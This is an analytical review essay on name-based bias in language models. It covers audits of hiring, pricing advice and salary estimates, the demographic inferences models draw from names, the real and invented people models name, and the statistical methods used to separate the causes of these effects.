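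A more serious problem is that the prompt hints at the correct answer. For a participant with blue eyes, the system asked GPT-4o to complete a sentence ending in "bl". The random pairs of letters always included at least one vowel, so they could never be "br" or "gr", and the model could answer "brown" or "green" only by correcting a less suitable fragment. It might have answered "blue" for any name. Subtracting the probability for an unnamed person doesn't solve this, because the subtraction affects only the part of the score with a weight of 0.05.

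In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on famous people, Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random pairs from 0 to 50. The success rate stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%, so the random pairs barely competed with the true one. The researchers did not run the test without the true pair.

To separate the three explanations, researchers could drop the hint and run the same questions with each participant's own name, with another name of the same gender and origin, and with no name. They would score all the answers against the participant's true details. Then

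> commonest answer = accuracy with no name
>
> inference = accuracy with the similar name − accuracy with no name
>
> memory = accuracy with the person's own name − accuracy with the similar name

The invented names in the study can't do this job, because nobody has true answers for people who don't exist.

*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a March 2026 follow-up by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, states that these mechanisms are "indistinguishable from the output alone" and warns against taking a correct answer as proof of memory. That is right for a single answer about a single person, but the comparison above could estimate how much each mechanism contributes across a few hundred people.

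### Are names good enough evidence?

Critics object that names are poor proxies for identity and that errors in guessing from them affect some groups more than others. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues made this argument about language technology in 2024. Lockhart and colleagues (2023) compared the guesses of several older name-based tools with how 19,924 scholars described themselves, and found that error rates differed widely between groups.

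The results for language models support the objection. In Florida, GPT-4.1-mini mislabelled about 9% of White voters and 51% of Black voters. The gap is smaller for better models, but Gemini 3 Flash still mislabelled 12% of White voters and 27% of Asian voters. The choice of categories can also exclude people. The Florida and North Carolina samples had only four groups, so they provide no evidence about Native Americans such as the Lumbee. A test that offers only "male" and "female" has no right answer for someone who is neither.

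The main reply is that researchers need such estimates to detect discrimination. Peng and colleagues had to use a program to guess the origins of scientists' names before they could show that American reporters mention some scientists by name less often. American regulators have used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans, because lenders are generally not allowed to ask borrowers their race.

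Errors don't necessarily make such estimates useless. If they are unrelated to the outcome, they make a gap look smaller than it is:

> measured gap = true gap × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the fraction of people labelled Black who are Black, and p₀ is the fraction of people given any other label who are Black. If p₁ is 0.8, p₀ is 0.1, and lenders reject Black applicants 10 percentage points more often than others, an investigator using these labels will still find the discrimination but will measure a gap of only 7 points.

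However, the Black applicants BISG misses tend to live in richer areas, where people are probably more likely to get loans. Those it labels correctly are therefore poorer than Black applicants as a whole, which could make the gap look too large. Language models may reduce this problem for Black applicants, but Dasanaike found that both Gemini and BISG made more errors about Hispanic voters as neighbourhood income rose.

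Some kinds of discrimination depend more on what a name suggests about a person than on who the person is. An employer who has seen only a CV can react only to the impression the name gives. A researcher studying that employer therefore needs data on how people perceive the name, and those data aren't wrong when an applicant's identity differs from that perception.

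## When changing only the name changes the answer

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. Some applicants had distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, and others had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. As Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), employers called back the applicants with White names 50% more often, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points among applications to the same employer.

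In a name-swap test of a language model, the researcher writes a prompt with a blank for the name, fills the blank with different names, and compares the answers. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so if the answers differ by more than chance, the name caused the difference. But the test can't show which feature of the name mattered. It could be the race the name suggests or the number of tokens in it.

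### Advice about a stranger

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used this method to test GPT-4's advice about people identified only by name. They used 40 names that Americans in an earlier survey had most consistently perceived as Black or White. All the Black names had the surname Washington, and all the White names had Becker. The researchers left out Denzel Washington because it is the actor's name.

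The prompts covered 14 situations in five areas. Each situation came in three versions: one with almost no detail, one with a description in words, and one that added a number the model could use as an anchor.

| Area | What the model had to estimate | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a bicycle, car or house | The first offer to make to the seller | Estimated value |
| Chess | The player's chance of winning | Player's rating |
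| Elections | The candidate's chance of winning | Money raised |
| Sports | The player's position in the draft | Positions of similar players |
| Hiring | The first salary offer | Previous salary |

They ran every combination of name and prompt 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Nyarko described the largest gaps in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). When the prompt gave no details about a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering about $150 to a seller with a White name and $75 to one with a Black name. For a car, the offers were about $18,000 and $16,000, respectively. The model gave city council candidates with White names a better chance of winning, but rated basketball players with Black names more highly. In chess it favoured men and showed no racial gap. Outside sports, Black women's names had the worst results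 overall. Five other models behaved similarly.

A low offer is bad for the seller but may suit the user who asked for advice. The audit therefore measured fairness to the people users ask about, who never see the conversation.

Most of the gaps disappeared when the prompt included a numerical anchor. Given a car's market value, GPT-4 suggested practically the same offer to everyone. Anchors probably work because they leave so little to guess. The standard chess rating formula, for example, gives a player rated 200 points above an opponent an expected score of about 76%, whatever their names are. Descriptions in words were less reliable. They narrowed the racial gap for bicycles and cars but created one for houses, and some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

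Nyarko attributes the gap to associations that the models reproduce from their training text. If people with Black names tend to sell cheaper cars on a site like Craigslist, a model given no other information about a car will predict a lower price when the seller has a Black name. The model is inferring the price from the seller's group, which fits the result that better information about the car removes the gap.

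The prompts also made the model guess by instructing it to reply only with a number "despite not having any details". A chatbot might otherwise have asked which car the user meant. Another weakness is that the racial comparison depends on just two surnames. Washington is also the name of a president, a state and a capital city, so part of the gap could come from the surname itself. The gender comparison avoids this problem because the men and women had the same surnames.

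### The user's own name

People use ChatGPT to write their own résumés more often than to screen other people's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines whether it answers users differently because of their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time of the study it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

The OpenAI researchers took the first messages from real conversations and generated new replies to them with different names in the memory. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. They tried to sort about a million messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, but about two thirds fitted none of them.

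GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies to the same message and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers didn't label which user had received which reply, because when they did, GPT-4o rated nearly every difference as harmful, even when they had swapped the labels.

Replies vary by chance, so some pairs will look stereotyped even if the name has no effect. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that fitted the stereotype in reverse. One real message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Let p be the probability that a woman's name leads to education projects, and q the probability that a man's name does. If the judge counts every mismatched pair as a stereotype, the net rate is

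> p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user was called Ashley and 5% of the time when the user was called Anthony, so the net rate for this message would be about 45%.

Averaged over all tasks, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes in GPT-4o-mini was about 0.1%. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that older models reached about 1% in some domains. Replies to all groups were equally accurate and clear. Stories had the highest rates of stereotypes. The average is low partly because many requests, such as fixing a bug, leave little room for a stereotype. It is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone asks for a story or career advice.

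Eloundou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards good answers, greatly reduced the bias. According to The Decoder, the rate afterwards was at most 0.2%. For example, when a user called Melissa asked about "44:4", the model referred to the Bible and infants before this stage, but the finished o1-mini treated the message as a division problem for both Melissa and Anthony. Shwartz and colleagues had also found that later training could stop politicians' names from flipping a model's answers.

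The evidence about race is weaker. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with human ratings. For stereotypes about Black and Hispanic users, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.34. In the Hispanic comparison, GPT-4o and the humans agreed on the direction only 42% of the time. A low measured rate could therefore mean that GPT-4o missed stereotypes that people would notice. Outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the conversations are private. OpenAI still runs the test, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on it.

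### Hiring

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In their audit, published the same month, Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history but different names, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each applicant.

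Only the pairs in which the answers differ affect the gap:

> gap = (pairs where only the White applicant advanced − pairs where only the Black applicant advanced) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The next table gives results for six of the models. Positive numbers mean an advantage for White or male names, and negative ones mean an advantage for Black or female names.

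| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. The others showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female names. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and one model is weak evidence of how models in general behaved in 2023.

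Names can also have a large effect even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3.01 points, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. By the formula above, the White applicant did better in about 1,460 of these and the Black applicant in about 2,180. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of one.

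Women do worse when models estimate pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. All ten combinations of model and role gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Racial gaps varied more from model to model.

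The two versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The female version might be Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and the male version Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one. So the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as the ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as the senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the whole gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

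The two audits are compatible because deciding whom to interview is a choice, while estimating a salary is partly a factual question, and a model may give women lower figures because employers on average pay them less. Other recent hiring audits also mostly find that models prefer women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. In a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues with about 361,000 résumés, women scored higher but Black men scored lower, so an advantage for women doesn't imply one for every minority. Also in 2025, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details about the job produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, and that simply telling the models to be fair didn't prevent this.

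There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes one Indian study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the gender, caste or region of names in interview transcripts had no significant effect. It also cites an audit in which the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their demographics. Auditors who always list the same group first could therefore mistake the effect of order for a preference for that group.

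### Ranking students by name

In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini only a student's name and asked it to predict the student's maths score, suggest an hourly wage for a research assistantship, and estimate the student's chance of becoming a CEO. They combined first names and surnames into 45,000 full names. The next table gives the results for boys, then girls.

| Names | School maths score | Hourly wage | Chance of becoming a CEO |
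|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8, 88.7 | $20.40, $20.10 | 7.7, 7.6 |
| Indian | 85.6, 87.0 | $20.10, $19.60 | 7.1, 6.7 |
| White | 84.7, 86.7 | $20.10, $19.90 | 7.2, 8.3 |
| Hispanic | 82.2, 84.1 | $18.50, $18.20 | 6.2, 6.6 |
| Thai | 79.2, 79.8 | $17.90, $17.80 | 5.6, 5.7 |

Chinese names had the highest maths scores and wages, and Thai names had the lowest, so combining them as "Asian" would have hidden the largest gap in the table. As in the hiring audits, the direction of the gender gap depended on the question. Girls had higher maths scores than boys in every group but lower wages, although the wage difference for Thai names was not significant.

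Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also tested Western first names with Asian surnames. This raised the predicted school maths score by 1.8 points for Thai girls and by only 0.3 for Chinese girls and Thai boys, and lowered it by 2.1 for Chinese boys. In this comparison, Chinese boys led Thai boys by 5.3 points instead of 8.6, so the order of the groups is better established than the size of the gaps. A teacher would also normally give the model a piece of the student's work, and the Stanford results suggest that such relevant information could shrink the name's effect.

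The same researchers extended the test to other languages and scripts in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026). They used names from nine ethnic groups and prompts in English, Chinese and Thai. For the Chinese and Thai prompts, they wrote the names first in Latin letters and then in the script of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 predicted each person's score in a maths competition and rated how authentic the person was.

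DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, with White, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom. GPT-4o-mini's rankings depended on the script. They were nearly the same in all three languages for names in Latin letters, with an average correlation of 0.94. The average correlation between rankings for names in Latin letters and those for names in the other scripts was 0.66. White names rose from third place to first when the names were in Chinese or Thai script, and Chinese names fell to sixth when both the prompt and the names were in Thai.

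The maths rankings were still fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.66, although Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe some of the rankings as inversely correlated. Ratings of authenticity changed more. With GPT-4o-mini, Thai names came last of the nine groups in English and first in Thai. The model may associate different stereotypes with each script. It may also have been trained on so few examples of some names in Thai script that it hardly recognised them, as Gopal and colleagues found with names in Devanagari. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because rewriting a name in another script also changes its tokens and its frequency in the training text.

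### What else a name suggests

Researchers who use a name to represent a race also change everything else the name suggests. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that Americans infer education, income and citizenship from names. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe a study of brothers, who have the same parents and race. A boy named Damarcus scored 1.1 percentile points lower in maths and reading than his brother Dwayne, but 0.75 higher than his brother Da'Quan. The study linked the differences to teachers' expectations of children whose names they associated with low status.

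A name can also suggest an age or call up a particular person. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, came across a likely example of the latter when they checked which race their models associated with each surname. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, classified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean". They concluded that a title can obscure a person's race, but Phi-2 may just have associated "Mr. Bean" with the comic character.

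If names are a good stand-in for race, other signs of race should change a model's answers in the same way. In January 2026, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B for advice about health, salaries and the law, using 14.8 million prompts in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender. Some prompts included a first name, some stated the user's race and gender, some began with an earlier conversation by a Black or White user, and some were written in African American English.

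Across the three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave clearly opposite racial gaps in eight of the nine combinations, one favouring Black users and another favouring White users. The count for gender was also eight. A researcher using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of the cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely went against the majority on race and never did on gender, but the racial gaps they produced were mostly close to zero.

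Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with the same question without a cue. The changes produced by three separate lists of Black names had a correlation of about 0.99, but so did the changes produced by Black names and by White names. Most of what the lists have in common must therefore be the effect of adding any name at all. The average correlation between dialect and the other cues was only 0.49, but the opposite gaps are better evidence than these correlations that the cues aren't interchangeable.

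One reason for the disagreement is that a first name may be a weak sign of race to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, it answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of the prompts with Black names, depending on the list of names, and for 99.3% of the prompts that said the user was Black. A model may still use information that doesn't appear in its answer, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could detect race from surnames with the most extreme racial shares in the census. But GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher for users it guessed were Black than for those it guessed were White, whereas the race that the name was meant to signal had no significant effect. The difference by guessed race is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control the model's guesses.

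The dialect test used the ordinary question in standard English as its White comparison, although people of every race use standard English. Rewriting a question in dialect also changes its grammar and vocabulary, and OLMo's answers changed with the dialect even though it never identified the users who wrote in it as Black. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several cues and report the results for each one separately.

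### A test with matched names

Using several cues would show whether a gap occurs only with names, but not which feature of the names causes it. White men's names tend to be the most frequent in training text and the most likely to be a single token, so lists of typical White and Black names usually differ in both frequency and token length. An and Rudinger found that token length and race can each change a model's mistakes, so a gap between two such lists could come from either.

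To separate them, a researcher could choose names from different groups that are alike in bearer count, in how often they appear in the training text, and in number of tokens. When exact matches are scarce, a regression can adjust for what remains:

> answer = a × group + b × log(bearers) + c × log(mentions) + d × tokens + effect of the prompt + noise

Here "mentions" is the sum of the mention counts of everyone with the name, and a is the gap between groups when names are alike in the other three respects. The 2020 census tables supply the bearer counts. OLMo would be a good model to test because Mozafari and colleagues have already indexed its training text. The researcher should drop any name for which one celebrity has a large share of the mentions, and match the rest on typical birth year and perceived social class. Running some prompts twice with the same name would show how much the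 answers vary by chance.

The test would also need many names. If the typical answers for names in the same group have a standard deviation s, and repeated answers for one name have a standard deviation t, then with k names per group and r repetitions of each,

> standard error of the gap = √(2 × (s²/k + t²/(k × r)))

More repetitions can't make up for a short list of names. Suppose a model is estimating salaries, s is $1,000 and t is $2,000. With 20 names per group and 100 repetitions of each, the standard error is about $322. Increasing the repetitions to 10,000 only reduces it to $316, but using 80 names per group with 25 repetitions each reduces it to $170 with the same number of prompts as the first design.

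No published audit seems to hold all three features constant. An and Rudinger balanced token length but not frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei came closest by matching names on how many people have them, but they couldn't count how often the names were mentioned, and they studied tokens rather than racial gaps. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names and gives men and women of the same ethnic group the same surname, so surnames can't explain the gender gaps. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of ethnic group and gender, so a few odd names can't explain their results, but they didn't match the names on frequency.

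Wei and colleagues had models predict how much money one player would entrust to another. To choose surnames for the experiment, they started with the most common ones in each group rather than those whose bearers were most likely to belong to it. This avoids obscure names, but the names still aren't equally common across groups. Begay, one of their leading Native American surnames, had 17,553 bearers in the 2010 census, while Smith, which came third for Black Americans, had 2.4 million. A common name can also be a poor sign of race, since only 23% of those Smiths were Black. So for each model, the researchers kept only the surnames it associated with the intended group.

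### Does the cause matter?

Salinas and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't isolate race, but argue that it doesn't have to. In American law, disparate impact means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification, even if nobody intended it. In the Supreme Court case they cite, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a company required a high school diploma for promotion. This disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company couldn't show that a diploma was relevant to the job. If a model gives people worse offers because their names are rare, and those people are disproportionately Black, that could also be disparate impact.

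This is a good reply about harm. Someone who loses an interview is no better off if the cause was the number of tokens in their name. Matching names on frequency could even hide part of the harm, since some names may be rare in training text partly because of unequal treatment, such as the gaps in science reporting that Peng and colleagues found.

The cause matters more in deciding whether a gap is justified. Nyarko gives the example of a chatbot that recommends safer investments to customers with Black names. These customers have less money on average, so safer investments might suit many of them better. But the advice would be wrong for every wealthy customer with such a name, and the chatbot could instead ask how much money the customer has. Nyarko argues that a company should use names this way only if it has deliberately decided to.

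A gap between distinctive names also doesn't measure the gap between whole groups. Suppose a model rates distinctively Black names 5 points lower than all other names, and that 20% of Black applicants and no White applicants have such names. Black applicants would then lose 1 point on average, but those with distinctive names would each lose 5 points and the rest would lose none.

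## Whom models name when nobody is specified

When a user asks for a great composer, an expert on topology or a hero for a story, the model has to supply the name, whereas in a name-swap test the researcher supplies it. The person the model names may be real or invented.

### The greatest artist, in ten languages

Goethals and Rhue (2025), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest artist?" They combined 15 professions, five adjectives and the ten most widely used languages, and ran each combination five times on each model. This produced 750 answers per profession, with an average of 5.8 names each. The table shows the percentage of answers that included each person.

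| Profession | Most often named | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | Alan Turing, 96.4% | John von Neumann, 48.5% |
| Economist | Adam Smith, 96.3% | John Maynard Keynes, 69.2% |
| Artist | Leonardo da Vinci, 93.2% | Pablo Picasso, 67.7% |
| Writer | William Shakespeare, 87.9% | Leo Tolstoy, 55.6% |
| Political figure | Mohandas Gandhi, 71.2% | Nelson Mandela, 61.9% |
| Chemist | Marie Curie, 67.9% | Dmitri Mendeleev, 65.6% |

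The language of the question made little difference to the top names. Isaac Newton was the most frequent mathematician and Shakespeare the most frequent writer in all ten languages. The most frequent political figure was Gandhi in six languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Language affected the less frequent names more. The models named 918 different people in Urdu and 468 in French, and languages with similar vocabularies tended to produce similar lists.

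Goethals and Rhue measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of mentions and approaches 1 when one person gets them all. It was between 0.85 and 0.89 for every profession. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret than these high values, because the coefficient includes only people whom a model named at least once, so a long list of rarely named people raises it. If a model named two people 50 times each, the coefficient would be 0. If it also named 98 others once each, its answers would be more varied, but the coefficient would rise to about 0.49.

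The study also has no human comparison. Many people would name Shakespeare too, so without that comparison the study can't show whether the models' answers are narrower than those of the people who speak these languages.

### Asking for an expert

A model can give a wrong answer when a student asks it to suggest a supervisor, because the student needs someone who is alive and works in the right field. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) began a series of audits called *Whose Name Comes Up?* by asking six open models for physicists. The models mostly named real scientists, but they were less accurate when the request specified a field, a period or a career stage. They favoured senior and highly cited people, named too many White scientists and too few Asian ones, and reproduced the male majority in physics.

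In the second audit, which covered 22 models, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested three ways a user might try to change the list. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changed the names from run to run but hardly changed the mix of people. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but fewer of the names matched real physicists. Accuracy also fell when they asked only for women, but stayed high when they asked only for men. Web search, which they tested on only two Gemini models, made the lists less diverse.

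That audit counted a name as real only if it matched an author in the journals of the American Physical Society, so a physicist who had never published there would count as invented. Some of the apparent errors in the lists of women could therefore be the names of real people, though the audit doesn't show how many.

The third audit went beyond physics to cover six disciplines. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 prompts to 43 models. Each prompt told the model that it was a student or a recruiter in one of five countries and asked for one, five or ten professors. The country explained 24% of the variance in the lists' ethnic diversity and 31% in their geographic diversity. The model explained about 2% of each, and the language (English, Spanish or German) explained almost none. More capable models made fewer mistakes but named much the same kinds of people.

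Prompts set in Japan produced the least diverse lists and the most-cited scholars. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that bibliographic databases may have merged researchers with the same romanised name, an error that also inflated some citation counts in Li's test. Asking for ten people instead of one lowered the share of real scholars who worked in the requested field by about 42 percentage points.

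Not every audit has found a demographic skew. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) found no significant difference in gender or race between the people whose papers models recommended and the real distribution. The models were older, and asking for papers may produce a different mix of people than asking for the names of experts.

### Asking for an estate agent

Models with web search can name people who are not well known. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) had four such models recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. Żatuchin, who works for the company Rankfor.AI, collected 2,400 answers on a single day in July 2026.

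At least 25.8% of the answers named an individual. The rate was 35.4% for estate agents and 9.1% for insurance brokers. Across models, it ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5. Some GPT-5.6 Sol answers named nobody and instead contained a question about which Dublin or Warsaw the user meant. Answers that named someone cited the person's own website 2.6 percentage points more often than other answers did.

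Żatuchin also compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn, and the models named only 26 of them. The true number is somewhat higher because the matching software missed some names. It couldn't read names that began with an accented capital letter, so it never counted one Baltic car seller whom the models named in 19 answers.

### Kira Voss, Marcus Chen and Elias

The range of names is often even narrower when the person is fictional. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a character's name 100 times for each of several roles, after noticing that Claude kept suggesting the surname Voss. The spaceship pilot had the surname Voss in 40 runs, and was Kira Voss in 31 of them. All 100 women living in York were called Eleanor, and 99 of the 100 men were called Thomas. The software developer was Marcus Chen in all 100 runs.

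In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models 30 different prompts asking for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. When the prompt asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together in 23% of its answers.

The name a model uses most depends heavily on the character's role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named every software developer Marcus Chen in Voss's tests, but it never used that name for the solo experts in Brzozowski and Chung's, most of whom were scientists.

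The name Elena Vasquez had fallen to 6% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic deliberately suppressed it, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. The fall also doesn't show that Claude's names became more varied, because they tracked a fixed list of names and could have missed another name that replaced it.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four recent models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, but also "baker" and "mayor", so the stories are less alike than the figure suggests. Still, according to IFLScience's *AI Is Obsessed With A Lighthouse Keeper Called Elias Thorne*, the name Elias appeared in more than a quarter of the stories and a lighthouse in more than half.

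*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories people posted on a Reddit writing forum with stories that models wrote from the same prompts. Readers judged the models' stories to be much more alike than the human ones. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to make their stories more varied.

### Who gets which part

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, examined what invented names suggest about race. They collected 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships from five models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers estimated it from each character's name, counting a name as partly White and partly Black if it had bearers in both groups. They then calculated

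> representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

If a model drew names at random from the population, every ratio would be about 1. Depending on the model and the setting, White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, with median ratios of about 1.25 to 1.34. The median ratios for the other groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66.

Half of the prompts had one character with more power than the other, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. For these, the researchers calculated

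> subordination ratio = group's share of the weaker characters / group's share of the stronger characters

In stories about work, the median ratio for Asian women was 3.75, meaning that they made up a much larger share of the patients and other dependent characters than of the doctors and bosses. The ratio for White men was 0.69. In stories about school, however, the ratio was 0.45 for Asian women and 0.25 for White women, so both were more often the star student. The paper's abstract states that the models were "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters, but these group medians are far smaller.

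The five models are obsolete. A more recent audit, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), covers the people models invent for 41 occupations, and Żatuchin reports that it found stable patterns of race and gender. Names common in Claude's later output include Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okafor, which suggest Hispanic, Chinese and Nigerian origins, so a cast can be ethnically mixed and still be the same in story after story.

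### How a small lead becomes a large one

Part of the explanation is the way a model picks its next token. If p_i is the probability the model gives to name i, and T is the temperature, then the chance of picking that name is

> p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all names j)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each name with the probability it has learned. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to pick the most probable name, and at 0 it always does. The next table shows this for five names with invented probabilities, treating each name as a single token.

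| Name | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 28% | 26% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| D | 15% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| E | 10% | 4% | 0.3% | 0% |

If a model is 1.2 times as likely to give name A as name B at a temperature of 1, it is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as likely to do so at a temperature of 0.2. Similarly, if Leonardo is the model's most likely answer when a user asks for one artist, even by a small margin over Picasso, the model will name Leonardo every time at a temperature of 0.

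But temperature can't explain Aris Thorne, because Brzozowski and Chung ran their tests at a temperature of 1. The model itself must have given that name a very high probability. Hamilton and Mimno traced the problem to the training that follows the initial stage. Names such as Elias and Elara are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they occur in preference data, the collections of better and worse answers that developers use to train assistants.

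A standard formula shows how this training can turn a rare name into a favourite. In its ideal form,

> new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for an answer and β sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose a model would originally have called its hero Elias 1% of the time, stories about Elias earn 0.5 more reward than others, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of Elias by e⁵, or about 148, and the model picks the name 60% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. Raters don't have to like the name itself. They may just prefer a kind of story in which it happens to be common.

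Hamilton and Mimno were surprised to find that lighthouse stories are a small minority even in the data used for this later training. A small set of examples can apparently have a large effect, but the researchers don't establish which step of each company's training was responsible.

### Do the people whom models name get named more?

Goethals and Rhue warn that models could narrow what people know over time. If students and journalists write about the people a model suggests, later models will learn from that writing and suggest the same people more often. Barolo told Computer Weekly about a similar loop in scholarly search, where sorting authors by citations makes the most cited ones more likely to be read, and so to be cited again.

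The loop strengthens a lead only if models exaggerate it. Let h be a person's share of the coverage that humans write, s her share of the text the current model learned from, f(s) her share of that model's output, and a the fraction of the next model's training text that comes from the current one. Then

> her share of the next model's training text = (1 − a) × h + a × f(s)

Suppose humans give one painter 55% of the coverage and her rival 45%. If models reproduce the shares they learn, the shares stay the same. If models exaggerate the lead as in the example with a temperature of 0.5, and 30% of each new model's training text comes from the previous model, her share rises to about 58% and stops there. If 80% comes from the previous model, it rises to about 90%. The lead therefore grows more when people write less of the training text.

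The best evidence that models' favourite names spread comes from nonexistent people on the research network ResearchGate. Brzozowski and Chung searched the site for pages that combined surnames models favour, such as Vasquez and Thorne, and for pages that combined similar surnames models don't favour, such as Ramirez and Fletcher. The comparison surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026, while the favourites rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026.

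They also found 1,655 papers on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, that were attributed to two journals that don't exist. The papers carried publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the uploaders had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had searched for the journals rather than her name.

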